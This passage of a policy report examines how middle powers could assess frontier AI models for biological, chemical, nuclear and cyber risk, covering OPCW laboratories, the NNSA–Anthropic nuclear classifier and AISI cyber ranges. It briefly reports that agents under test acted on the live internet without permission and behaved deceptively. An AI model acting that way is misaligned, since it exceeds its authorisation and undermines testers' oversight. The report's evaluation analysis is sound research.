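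Some dangerous users already have scientific expertise. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* reported in September 2026 that the company had blocked scientists whose use of its models could support biological weapons development. A government would learn little about how much AI helps such users from a study of beginners.

### How much of this needs secret knowledge

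The case for relying on civilian experts is strongest when assessing how much AI helps novices. Novices start from public sources, so assessors can measure uplift against those same sources. The first obstacles novices face are in ordinary laboratory work, which university virologists and chemists know at least as well as anyone in a defence ministry. Staff at public-health laboratories handle dangerous pathogens when they investigate outbreaks, so they can tell whether instructions for handling them are realistic. Hong and colleagues consulted national security experts on their study's design and the risks of publishing, but the tasks in the study were standard techniques.

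Civilians already do much of this work. SecureBio, a non-profit that also works for governments under contract, developed the Virology Capabilities Test, a leading question set in this field, and describes it in *2025 in Review* as its main project of the year. *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel, 2025) reports that the teams testing models for American developers typically consist of biosecurity experts and specialists in adversarial testing. Many of the world's top biosecurity experts come from Canada, the UK and the European Union. Several middle powers therefore have the right experts at home, some of whom already assess models for American companies.

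Assessors can avoid some sensitive material by testing models on harmless substitutes. Bloomfield and colleagues describe tests in which a model has to engineer a harmless organism, as a proxy for its creativity with a dangerous one. Such a test requires a good molecular biologist but no secret information, although someone still has to judge whether skill with the harmless organism would transfer to the dangerous one.

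The opposing argument is that a dangerous substance still has to be made into a weapon, and defence scientists know what that takes. In states that once ran weapons programmes, they can study records of what was tried, including which steps failed and why. A university virologist has normally had no reason to learn this, and an ethics committee would be unlikely to approve experiments to find out. In December 2025, Bloomfield and colleagues thought that frontier models probably lacked the critical skills for turning an agent into a weapon, but that this might soon change. An institute whose staff do not know what those skills are would have trouble noticing the change.

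States and well-funded groups can hire trained scientists, so the early laboratory steps may not hold them back much. They are more likely to struggle at later stages, where published tests are weakest and records of old weapons programmes are most informative. The same is probably true of much chemical weapons work, in which states have far more experience than any terrorist group.

The harm from lacking secret knowledge also depends on what the assessors don't know. If they are unaware of a difficult late step, they will overstate the risk because they won't account for attackers failing there. In the earlier invented example, they would put the group's overall chance of success at 50% instead of 0.5%. The resulting false alarms would be expensive for developers and might reduce the institute's credibility, but the assessors would be unlikely to judge a dangerous model safe for this reason.

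Overlooking an alternative route is the worse mistake, because it can make a dangerous model look safe and the results won't reveal the error. A defence scientist can therefore probably help a civilian institute most by reading its threat model and saying whether anything important is missing. This might take days of work rather than a permanent post. Secrecy may hinder even this, since a "yes" without details still reveals that something is missing.

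Secret archives probably help less with novel weapons, because no government has records of a weapon that nobody has made. Experience of what generally makes biological and chemical agents usable would still help somewhat, but leading scientists are better placed to judge whether a model can do original science, and most of them work outside defence.

A civilian institute could probably do most of the work on novices and known weapons, with a defence scientist checking the threat model. It could also recruit leading researchers to examine a model's originality. It would be much less able to judge how much a model helps a state programme or a trained group with the later stages of a weapon, and it would have to state in its assessment that it had not covered those stages.

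Even if no government has classified a developer's confidential test results, US export controls can treat them as restricted technical data. A foreign virologist with the right knowledge may then need an American licence to see what the model wrote.

### The OPCW's designated laboratories

A government looking for chemical weapons specialists can start from the public list of national laboratories that the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has tested and approved. The OPCW oversees the treaty that bans these weapons, and it relies on the laboratories because it has limited means of analysing samples itself. OPCW's *Designated Laboratories* explains that they analyse samples from inspections of chemical plants, visits to storage sites and investigations of alleged attacks. The OPCW does not reveal which laboratory worked on which case.

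A laboratory usually begins with a preliminary competency test. It then takes official proficiency tests, in which it must correctly identify and report what is in the samples it receives. Dstl scientists have helped prepare such samples, which simulate the investigation of a suspected release. In WiredGov's *A quarter century of chemical weapons prevention*, one of these scientists describes taking the test, with 15 days from opening the samples to reporting the result and work through the weekends.

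OPCW's *Status of Laboratories Designated for the Analysis of Authentic Environmental Samples* (2026) sets out the rules for gaining and keeping designation. A laboratory needs recognised accreditation for analysing chemical warfare agents and must have taken part in at least three of the last five official tests. Its three most recent grades must be three As, or two As and a B. It must normally take a test at least once every calendar year, and a poor grade can lead to suspension or loss of designation.

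The rules above apply to environmental samples such as soil or water. A separate designation covers biomedical samples and requires more sensitive instruments and experience with biological material. An Australian defence scientist told Defence Connect that a laboratory must pass two consecutive annual tests to earn the biomedical designation, and that it loses the designation if it later fails a single test.

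In March 2026, the environmental list had 29 laboratories in 24 countries. Apart from the US, the UK, China and Russia, the members were:

| Region | Countries with a designated laboratory |
|---|---|
| Europe | Belgium, Finland, France, Germany, Netherlands, Norway, Poland, Romania, Spain, Sweden, Switzerland, Türkiye |
| Asia and the Pacific | Australia, India (two), Iran, Japan, Pakistan, Singapore, South Korea (two) |
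| Latin America | Brazil |

Seven of the nine countries that helped found the international network of AI institutes are on the list. Canada and Kenya are the two exceptions. The United Arab Emirates, which is investing heavily in AI, is also missing. A country that is not listed may still have chemical weapons specialists, because its government may have chosen not to seek this designation or may keep its experts elsewhere.

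Membership also changes. The OPCW (2024) counted 30 laboratories in 25 countries in August 2024. An Algerian police laboratory gained designation that year, the first in Africa according to an OPCW bulletin, but the list of March 2026 does not include it. Four of the 29 laboratories on the newer list were under temporary suspension. These appear to be the laboratories of Japan, Poland and Romania and one of India's two, the only four whose published grades seem to fall short of the rule on the last three tests. A Japanese AI institute looking for chemists should not give a suspension too much weight, because a laboratory can misidentify a compound under time pressure and still employ people who understand chemical weapons very well.

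Rival states cooperate on the tests. For a biomedical test in 2026, the OPCW arranged for Britain's Dstl to help prepare the samples and for a Chinese military laboratory to help evaluate the results (OPCW, 2025). Middle powers do this work too. In the 58th environmental test, which involved 32 laboratories from 25 countries, a South Korean defence laboratory prepared the samples and a Spanish one evaluated the results (OPCW, 2026). The OPCW also pairs experienced laboratories with newer ones and arranges staff exchanges between them. A country without a designated laboratory can get help to build one, although building it takes long-term investment.

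Governments can share this skill so widely because it is mostly about detection. An analyst identifies the chemicals in a sample. Someone assessing an AI model has to judge whether a person with an intention and some instructions could make a weapon, where they would probably fail, and whether the model's advice would get them past that point. The proficiency tests cover sample processing, analysis, the chain of custody and reporting, so a laboratory could earn top grades for years without anyone on its staff having considered how a small group would try to produce an agent, or how much an AI model would help.

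The two kinds of knowledge overlap. Analysts who recognise the traces an agent leaves know a good deal of the relevant chemistry, and they could check many of the questions and answer keys in a chemical test. They are also used to handling sensitive results under confidentiality agreements. Many of their laboratories belong to larger defence research organisations, such as Sweden's FOI, Norway's FFI and Singapore's DSO, where colleagues may have studied production and use. Dstl and Lawrence Livermore are also designated laboratories. An AI institute in Seoul or Singapore could sensibly start with the designated laboratory, but it should ask specifically for people who have studied how chemical weapons programmes worked and why some failed.

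## Assessing nuclear risk

Nuclear weapon design has no pool of experts comparable to those for chemical and biological weapons. Laboratories in two dozen countries practise identifying chemical weapons, and university virologists can write much of a test for biological risk. But the nine states that have nuclear weapons all keep their designs secret, and most of the people who could tell whether a model has described a weapon correctly work, or used to work, for one of those governments.

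### Why the answers are secret

Suppose a tester asks a model to solve a problem in weapon design, and it produces several pages of physics. A civilian physicist can rework the equations and catch some mistakes. But correct equations can still rest on a wrong assumption about how materials behave inside an exploding weapon, and much of the evidence on that comes from secret tests. An institute can check a doubtful biology protocol by having a laboratory try a harmless version, but it cannot do this with a bomb design. A tester without design knowledge may therefore raise the alarm over a plausible but wrong answer, or dismiss one that would help someone design a weapon.

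A civilian tester would be bad at elicitation. A weapons scientist who sees an almost correct answer knows which follow-up question might lead the model to correct it, while a civilian may not realise the answer was close.

Weapons scientists brought in to help with an assessment may create a classified document just by writing down the correct answers. Under the Atomic Energy Act, certain information about nuclear weapons is Restricted Data from the moment it exists, even if the person who worked it out never saw a government file. Zhang and Henderson argue in *AI "Born Secret"?* that this rule may well apply to what a model writes, including instructions pieced together from public sources.

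Their argument is untested for AI, but the US government has treated people this way. In 1976 John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate, designed a nuclear weapon on paper from public information, and the government classified his work. Three years later a court temporarily stopped The Progressive magazine from publishing an article on the hydrogen bomb that Howard Morland had based on interviews and public material. The government accepted that the science was already public but objected that nobody had disclosed certain concepts together before.

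Language models are good at combining scattered facts, so a test of their nuclear knowledge could produce new secrets. An American institute that ran such a test on ordinary computers might end up with classified material on its servers, and staff without clearance would have no way to recognise it.

### Testing Claude in a top-secret cloud

To have its model tested by people with access to nuclear secrets, Anthropic began working in April 2024 with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy that maintains the country's nuclear weapons. According to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info*, NNSA specialists first red-teamed Claude 3 Sonnet to see whether people could misuse it for purposes such as developing weapons. The pilot ran until February 2025 so that they could also test the newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

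Anthropic used its existing partnership with Amazon Web Services to prepare the model for government use. It believed this was the first time anyone had used a frontier model in a top-secret environment. The specialists could presumably ask classified questions there.

Anthropic withheld the findings because they were sensitive, but said it planned to share them with scientific laboratories and other organisations. Outsiders therefore know that the tests took place but not whether either model gave any uplift.

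After a year of red-teaming, the NNSA and Anthropic began to build a safeguard. The NNSA gave Anthropic a list of indicators that help distinguish conversations about developing nuclear weapons from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. Anthropic says the NNSA developed the list "at a classification level such that it could be shared" with its team. This probably means the list is controlled but not classified, since Anthropic's staff could use it to build a safeguard for a commercial product.

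Anthropic turned the list into a classifier, a program that labels conversations as concerning or benign. The NNSA could not share classified examples for testing, and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations. Anthropic therefore took example prompts from the NNSA and generated synthetic ones, more than 300 according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. Anthropic ran these through the classifier, the NNSA checked the results against the correct labels, and Anthropic improved the classifier and repeated the process.

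In the reported test, the classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones. Overall, 96.2% of its labels were correct.

These figures measure how well the classifier recognises suspicious conversations, not whether Claude's answers would have helped the person asking. A government with the same tool could monitor how people use a model, but it would still need weapons specialists to find out how dangerous the model is.

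### How little a clean test proves

Anthropic took the absence of false alarms to suggest that the classifier would not flag legitimate discussions, but the test was much too small to establish this. If a classifier wrongly flags a share p of harmless prompts, the chance that it flags none of n such prompts is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives about 3/n as the highest false-alarm rate still reasonably compatible with no false alarms. If half of the 300 prompts were harmless, n would be 150 and that rate would be 2%, or 20,000 false flags in a million harmless conversations.

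Anthropic does not publish how many of the 300 prompts were harmless, but its other figures imply about 80. Every error was a harmful prompt that the classifier missed. These misses were 5.2% of the harmful prompts and 3.8% of all prompts, so about 73% of the prompts must have been harmful (3.8 ÷ 5.2). With about 80 harmless prompts, the upper bound on the false-positive rate is about 3.7%, or 37,000 false flags in a million harmless conversations.

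The million conversations here are about nuclear subjects, since those are what the harmless prompts were meant to represent. A classifier is much less likely to flag a request for a recipe. The true false-alarm rate may also be far below 3.7%, but to show that it was below one in 10,000, Anthropic would have needed about 30,000 harmless prompts with no false alarms.

The mix of prompts also makes the 96% figure less impressive, because a program that flagged everything would have scored 73% on this test. Almost all real conversations are harmless, so the false-alarm rate matters far more in use than on the test. Suppose that a million conversations about nuclear subjects include 100 from people who want to build a weapon. The classifier would catch about 95 of them. If it also flagged 0.1% of the harmless conversations, it would raise about 1,000 false alarms, and fewer than one flag in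 ten would be correct. With a false-alarm rate of 3.7%, about one flag in 390 would be correct.

The detection figure is based on more data. The classifier missed about 11 of some 220 harmful prompts, which is compatible with a true miss rate of roughly 3% to 9% on prompts of this kind. However, someone hiding what they want may write prompts very different from the NNSA's examples. Repeated rounds of improvement can also make a classifier look better than it is unless the last round uses new prompts, and Anthropic does not say whether it did.

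Anthropic has since run the classifier on a portion of real Claude conversations, where it did produce false alarms. When events in the Middle East drew attention to nuclear weapons, the classifier flagged some users who were only discussing the news. Anthropic cleared these users with a second tool, which has more context because it summarises several flagged conversations together. The classifier also caught the company's own red-teamers, who did not know it was running. Anthropic says the classifier works well in practice but gives no error rates for real use.

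### Who else has received it

Anthropic presented the project as a blueprint for other developers and said it would share its approach through the Frontier Model Forum. A spokesperson told FedScoop that other companies could easily implement the tool. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2026) links to Anthropic's account of the classifier when discussing possible safeguards, but names no other company that has adopted the classifier.

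No other developer or government seems to have announced that it has received the indicator list or the classifier. Some may have received them without saying so, since the Frontier Model Forum releases its nuclear work only after expert review, according to its *AI-Nuclear Workstream*. But Anthropic offered its blueprint to developers working "in partnership with NNSA". A company or AI institute in Seoul or Paris could copy the method from the published description, but it would need either the NNSA's consent to use the list or its own weapons specialists to write another.

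Even Anthropic's access to the NNSA has become uncertain. In February 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after the company refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. Axios reported in *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* (2026) that Claude was available at the time across Lawrence Livermore, a nuclear weapons laboratory. An NNSA spokesperson said the Department of Energy was reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and its uses of the company's technology (Salem, *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*, 2026).

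The Pentagon also labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and in September the company lost its legal challenge to the label (Croxton, 2026, *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*). Officials can still test a model for dangers after they stop using it for their own work, and the US AI institute still had a testing agreement with Anthropic in May 2026. Neither the NNSA nor Anthropic appears to have said whether the nuclear tests have continued. Anthropic has meanwhile been recruiting its own analysts for nuclear, chemical and biological harm, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic safety hiring targets nuclear and bio harm*.

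### Do chatbots matter for nuclear proliferation?

Assessing nuclear risk is worthwhile only if a chatbot could bring someone closer to a bomb, and there are good reasons to doubt that. The basic science dates from the 1940s and much of it is public, as Phillips showed with his student project half a century ago. Plutonium and highly enriched uranium are far harder to get. The Frontier Model Forum held workshops with nuclear security experts in 2025 and concluded that the main bottleneck for a malicious actor is access to nuclear material, not knowledge.

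The political scientist Alexander Montgomery suggests that states may struggle to absorb AI into their nuclear programmes, as they did with earlier technologies that required practical skill and competent institutions.

Allison and Herzog reply in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) that AI differs from those technologies. It is a general-purpose product that companies and universities already use, so most governments can find people who know how to work with it. They compare this with Ukraine, where drone-racing hobbyists became the core of the country's military drone operations. They also expect AI to replace some of the tacit knowledge that weapons programmes once built up through years of practice.

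One reply to the point about materials is that making nuclear material also takes knowledge. A state might use AI to help plan uranium enrichment, model reactors or reprocess spent fuel. Combined with 3D printing, AI might also help it make parts that export controls now stop it from buying. This could make a secret programme harder to find. Inspectors and intelligence agencies watch for the production of nuclear material because it usually needs large, visible plants, whereas a weapon's final assembly can take place in a small laboratory. If the plants become smaller, inspectors and agencies would lose some of their best warning of a weapons programme.

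Allison and Herzog compare a would-be nuclear state's ability to hide its weapons programme, P, with the rest of the world's ability to detect it, D. Their index is P − D, and a positive value favours the state that is hiding. They start with P at 20 and D at 50 because detection currently has the advantage, which gives an index of −30. They assume that P grows along an S-shaped curve, quickly at first and then more slowly, while D rises in occasional jumps after a crisis such as the discovery of Iraq's secret programme in 1991. If P doubled every two years and D stayed at 50, the index would turn positive in less than three years.

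The researchers chose the starting values by judgement, and they describe the index as a way to organise the problem, not a forecast. It can show how quickly a lead in detection might disappear if AI greatly helps proliferators, but it provides no evidence that AI will help them that much.

The sceptics seem to have the better case on terrorists seeking help with weapon design. Terrorists cannot realistically build an enrichment plant, so they would have to steal or buy material, and few thefts and illicit transfers are known. The sceptics' case is weaker for states that have uranium and industry but lack experience, though it is hard to say how much a chatbot would add for a government that can hire physicists and engineers. The NNSA's results would be the most direct evidence on what models know about weapons, but they are secret, and the models it is known to have tested are out of date.

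A model might also help someone steal nuclear material. Experts consulted by the Frontier Model Forum worried that a model could find a plant's weaknesses by combining public information about its layout, operations and suppliers. They also worried that it could help plan an attack or write convincing messages to deceive staff. The civilian nuclear industry has long been fairly open with the public, which was less risky when people had to request documents and read them by hand. The forum regards these findings as preliminary. But if the experts are right, AI could add to nuclear risk even when the main obstacle to building a weapon is getting the material, and the specialists needed to assess that risk are people who protect nuclear plants.

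### What a state without nuclear weapons can test

The Frontier Model Forum argues that assessors can avoid the need for secret weapons knowledge by studying the theft of nuclear material and the sabotage of nuclear facilities. Many more people specialize in these dangers than in weapon design. Details of plant security are often secret too, but each country holds the secrets of its own plants. A middle power with reactors can therefore get advice from its regulator and plant security staff without asking Washington first.

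Typing a real plant's weaknesses into a foreign company's model would be unwise. An institute could instead invent a plant, write a few hundred pages of realistic public documents about it, and hide several weaknesses that a reader can find only by combining documents. An uplift study could then measure how much the model helps volunteers find them. The security specialists who hid the weaknesses would know the correct answers, and the answer key would be much less sensitive than one for a real plant.

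Safeguards specialists could judge whether a model gives useful advice on diverting nuclear material or misleading inspectors. They use inspections, seals, cameras and operating records to check that civilian nuclear material stays where its owners say it is. They have studied how Iraq concealed undeclared sites and how the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan ran an illicit procurement network. Export-control officers could judge advice on buying restricted parts.

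Many states could assess radiological risk about as well as a nuclear power. A radiological weapon spreads radioactive material without a nuclear explosion, and hospitals and industry have suitable material. Medical physicists and radiation protection agencies know how this material is stored and handled, and how much harm it could do. An official at the US National Nuclear Security Administration told Axios that the agency wanted to test for radiological as well as nuclear risks, so a middle power that concentrates on radiological risks would be doing work the US also considers important.

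Enrichment and reprocessing are harder to classify. A few states without nuclear weapons enrich uranium commercially, and their engineers could tell whether a model's advice would work in a real plant. But these engineers have strict secrecy rules of their own, and an answer key on enrichment might need nearly as much protection as one on weapon design.

A non-nuclear state still lacks the expertise to assess a model's answers about weapon design itself, although its physicists and explosives experts could reject some wrong ones. They could learn more by doing design research, but if the state has promised under the Non-Proliferation Treaty not to acquire nuclear weapons, such research could look like the start of a weapons programme. The institute could ask a nuclear-armed ally whether a particular model's knowledge of weapon design is dangerous, but it would have very few ways to check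 the reply.

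## Assessing offensive cyber capability

A state without nuclear weapons may have to rely on an ally's judgment of whether a model can help design one, but it can test for itself whether a model can break into a computer. Assessors set up a machine with a weakness, direct the model to attack it, and see whether the model gets in, so they don't have to infer from a written answer whether the attack would have worked. The hard part is making the target resemble the systems real attackers face. Tests vary widely in realism, from a single flawed program to a simulated company network with people defending it.

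### From a single weakness to a defended network

The simplest test is a capture-the-flag challenge, a format from hacking competitions. Assessors hide a short piece of text, the flag, behind a weakness in a computer system, and the model has to retrieve it. A program can check the flag, so assessors can run a challenge many times without an expert to mark the attempts. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that no model could complete AISI's expert-level challenges before April 2025, and that a year later Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73% of the time.

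One good security engineer can probably write a challenge in a few days. Measuring its difficulty takes more work. AISI timed human experts on over a third of the short, self-contained tasks in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* and relied on expert estimates for the rest. It used these times to calculate a model's time horizon, the length of task, in expert time, that the model completes with an 80% success rate. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 this was 16 minutes.

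In February 2026 the institute estimated that the time horizon of the best models had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. At that rate it grows nearly sixfold in a year (2^(12/4.7) ≈ 5.9). The institute's longest task takes an expert 12 hours. A task as demanding for models a year later would take an expert about 70 hours, and the institute would have to pay several experts to complete it to measure that time reliably.

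The newest models are already too capable for this test to measure fully. Mythos Preview completed all six tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt, even though AISI limited it to 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per task. Without the limit, models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a time horizon.

Vulnerability discovery is closer to what attackers do, because the model searches software in everyday use for flaws that nobody has reported. Mythos Preview found thousands of them in major operating systems and web browsers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. These tests take more skill to mark because there is no flag. A program can confirm that an input crashes the software, but a specialist has to judge whether an attacker could use the crash to take control. Marking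 is easier if assessors use an old version of a program with a flaw that its makers have since repaired, but the model's training data may include a description of the repair. If the model finds a new flaw, the institute has to tell the software's makers privately and keep the flaw secret until they repair it.

Finding a way into one program is only part of an attack. An intruder in a company's network also has to get from one machine to the next, and a single failure can end the attempt. A model that succeeds at each step 90% of the time and cannot retry would finish a 32-step attack only about 3% of the time (0.9³²). Assessors test long attacks in a cyber range, a simulated network that a model can attack without touching real systems. Engineers have to create the machines, accounts and connections, check for unintended shortcuts, and restore everything after each attempt. This work probably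 takes a small team months. In May 2026 even the UK institute had only two ranges.

Running a cyber range is cheaper than building one. The UK institute allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt, so ten attempts would use up to a billion. At a hypothetical price of $10 per million tokens, that would cost up to $10,000 per model.

Real companies also have software that watches for intruders and staff who respond to alarms. The two UK ranges had neither, so a model faced no penalty for actions that would normally set off an alarm. AISI plans ranges with active monitoring, software that looks for suspicious activity on each machine, and responses in real time. Building these takes people who have defended networks as well as people who have attacked them. The results may also be less consistent, because human defenders learn from one attempt to the next and the performance of automated defences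 depends on their settings.

### What the UK ranges have shown

The UK institute's cyber range The Last Ones simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network, from first reconnaissance to full takeover. The institute estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete it. In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts and completing 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. In May the institute reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. Anterola and colleagues report only 2 successful attempts for GPT-5.5, presumably from an earlier count.

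Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes the other range, Cooling Tower, as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. The April version of Mythos Preview never finished it, but the newer version did in 3 of 10 attempts.

Ten attempts per version are too few to compare the two precisely. If both versions were equally good and succeeded in 9 of their 20 combined attempts on The Last Ones, the older one would have three or fewer of those successes about 18% of the time. The Cooling Tower result makes a real improvement more likely. But a small gain in skill can greatly raise the completion rate on a long range. If all 32 steps were equally hard and a model could not retry, raising its success rate at each step from 96.3% to 98.4% would double its chance of finishing, from 30% to 60%.

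Both versions had the same name, so an institute that hears that an ally has tested a model should ask which version it was.

AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended company networks by itself once someone had given it access, but could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended network. Some sceptics accused Anthropic of exaggerating the danger, and Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) relays their point that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on several cyber benchmarks. This is a fair objection to treating Mythos as unique, but it does not make either model harmless. The cyber range results suggest that by May two companies had models that could complete a long attack.

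Later models have improved further. Epoch AI describes Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in June, as modestly better on cyber benchmarks, and Help Net Security said in November that Mythos 5.2 was better at finding bugs.

According to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography*, the NSA, CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director said on 2 December that American AI companies had recently disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some current cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments secret. The agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat, but they did not say which systems the discoveries affect. Having an AI attack a simulated office network would probably not have revealed the ability to make such discoveries, because such a test measures different skills.

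### Why smaller states can do much of this themselves

Cyber is probably the easiest of these fields for a middle power to assess, because so much of the expertise is in private companies. Banks, telephone companies and software makers pay testers to break into their systems with permission, and people can learn to do this without a security clearance. When Anthropic held Mythos back so that defenders could fix flaws first, it shared a preview with 150 key players in cyber defence, according to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA*. Many countries have security companies that an institute could hire or borrow people from.

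Many of the tools are public too. AISI publishes Inspect, its toolkit for running evaluations, and announced in June 2026 that it was releasing more of the software behind its tests. An institute that starts from this software can spend its engineers' time writing challenges that models have not seen in training.

Because a machine can check success, an institute has less need to trust a partner's results. If the partner shares a challenge and claims a model solved it, the institute can rerun the challenge. A range result is also easier to interpret than a biology score because the model carries out the attack itself, so assessors do not have to guess whether a beginner could follow its instructions. However, someone still has to start the attack, and in the UK tests the institute gave the model its first access to the network.

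### Keeping the agents inside the test

Testing a model's hacking ability is riskier than asking it biology questions, because a model with hacking tools may attack systems outside the test. In July 2026, agents being tested by the UK's AISI acted on the live internet without permission, and AISI disclosed their deceptive actions in August. AISI had published a toolkit for testing agents safely nearly a year before those tests, so good software is probably not enough without people who know how to set it up and who watch the runs.

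Before an institute accepts a dangerous model for testing, it needs engineers who can limit what the test computers can reach, and someone on duty with the authority to stop a test. It should also decide in advance whom to tell if an agent gets into a system outside the test.

Developers with many more engineers have also had trouble. Anthropic revealed an AI hacking incident in September 2026, which CBS News called the fourth of its kind. Leicht observes in *Locked Down* that the worst risks currently seem to come from the most safety-conscious organisations, including the UK institute, because they get access to the most dangerous models first. Each additional institute with such access is another place where a test can go wrong.

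### What signals agencies add

Signals agencies such as the NSA and Britain's GCHQ intercept foreign communications, break into foreign networks and help defend their own country's, so they can judge much better than a civilian institute how many real networks are as weak as a simulated one. DiMolfetta, citing The New York Times, reports that the NSA is using Mythos experimentally to test the defences of US military networks and to see how well it identifies weaknesses in networks belonging to China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. A civilian institute might get permission to test a model on its own government's networks, but not on those of a country such as Russia.

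These agencies also keep some unpublished vulnerabilities for their own operations. These make very good test questions because the assessors know the answer and the model's training data is unlikely to include it. But a vulnerability would lose much of its value if it became known, so the agency would want to run the test on a secure government computer, and it might refuse to use its most valuable vulnerabilities at all.

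Signals agencies can also judge what attackers are already able to do. A model that does 20 hours of expert work may turn a small criminal gang into a serious threat, but it would save a state with hundreds of hackers only about half a week of one person's time. The state would save far more if it ran thousands of copies at once. Someone who has followed that state's hackers for years is better able to judge whether a shortage of skilled people is limiting what they can do.

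A middle power's institute that gets a new model early can offer its own country's signals agency access to the model in exchange for advice. In April 2026 the NSA's British counterparts said they had access to Mythos through the UK institute, according to Axios' *NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026).

### Executive Order 14409 and its secret benchmark

Executive Order 14409, of 2 June 2026, calls for the classified American cyber benchmark and for a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models are above the threshold, but must consult other officials first. The White House text gives NIST only a consulting role. The benchmark covers only cyber risks, not biological, chemical or nuclear ones.

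A developer may ask the government whether a model in development is covered. If it is, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, whom the government helps choose.

The order did not define a covered frontier model but gave officials 60 days to do so (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). They reported meeting the deadline. According to Constantin's *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026), the benchmarks and thresholds are classified, while the framework for companies is unclassified but unpublished.

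Accounts differ on how much the companies knew. Constantin says that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft, but Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reports that all three had not yet seen the details shortly before a briefing in early August. Both accounts may be true if officials changed the draft or left the details out of it.

Secrecy stops developers from training their models on the test questions and keeps adversaries from working out which exploits the government can detect. *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* (Hickok, 2026) accepts the second point while criticising the order. OpenAI's Chris Lehane defended the order because the government knows about threats and has classified systems that companies lack, while the companies understand the models (IBM's *White House order creates classified benchmark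 for advanced AI models*). OpenAI has an interest in good relations with the administration, but he is right that neither side has all the necessary knowledge. An earlier draft set the access period at 90 days. Trump's adviser David Sacks welcomed the cut to 30 because companies could then take part without delaying their releases.

Christopher Koopman of the Abundance Institute objected that a company that declines to hand over its model can still be given the label, which comes from "a classified benchmark you can’t see or contest" (Breaking Defense). Hickok adds that the order does not require an unclassified summary for Congress, and that developers without security clearances may never learn how their own models scored. The Congressional Research Service notes that a voluntary scheme leaves gaps if major developers stay out, and that 30 days may be too short to identify the risks.

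The scheme may be less voluntary than the order suggests. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The Center concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but argues that it served as a threat to every other developer. Tom's Hardware reports that an analyst at the Cato Institute, which usually disagrees with the Center politically, also feared that officials could use their say over early access against companies in conflict with the administration.

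There seems to be less reason to keep the threshold secret than the questions. If officials said, for example, that a model is covered if it can take over an undefended network from start to finish, attackers would learn little that the UK institute has not already published. If the threshold were precise, a developer might try to make a model score just below it, but this would be difficult as long as the questions stayed secret.

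Allies who see neither the benchmark nor the threshold can make little use of the result. The order provides for sharing assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate" and does not mention foreign governments. An ally that learns the NSA has designated a model knows that the model exceeded some threshold, but not by how much or what the model did. If the ally hears nothing, the model may have fallen short, the NSA may not have tested it, or the NSA may have kept the decision secret. The threshold may also be wrong for the ally, because a model that poses little threat to American military networks could be dangerous to a small country whose hospitals run old software.

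The White House told developers in August 2026 that the testing programme also leaves out open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. On the same day, the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, said he wanted the whole world to prefer American open-source AI (Nextgov/FCW's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026)). The US government is therefore promoting models abroad that its own programme does not test, though allies can download and test them without permission.

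Smaller states need permission to access closed models, and the rules are unclear. Conner wrote in *The Many Open Questions* (October 2026) that it was still unknown whether the framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis by the British think tank RUSI, describes the June export controls as a direct demonstration of the power Washington can exert over any AI company. According to DiMolfetta, even parts of the NSA temporarily lost access to Mythos 5 during the export-control dispute.

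The December statement on cryptography left allies in a similar position. The White House repeated its assessment the next day that the threat was neither immediate nor widespread, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Such a threat could still be serious for a few systems, or become serious later. An ally's own cryptographers could check whether its military or diplomatic communications are at risk, but they would have to guess where to start without knowing which systems the discoveries affect.

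## What expertise middle powers already have

A government that cannot assess a dangerous model on its own may lack specialists, or it may have them but lack something else they need, such as information. For example, allied cryptographers had the skills to follow up the December warning about cryptography, but they did not have the details.

States face three shortages. Some have nobody who understands the weapon or attack in question. Others have such people in a defence laboratory or signals agency, but their AI institute has no arrangement for working with them. Still others have both the people and the arrangement but cannot obtain the model. These shortages are easy to confuse because each leaves the government without its own assessment.

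### Specialists, routes and models

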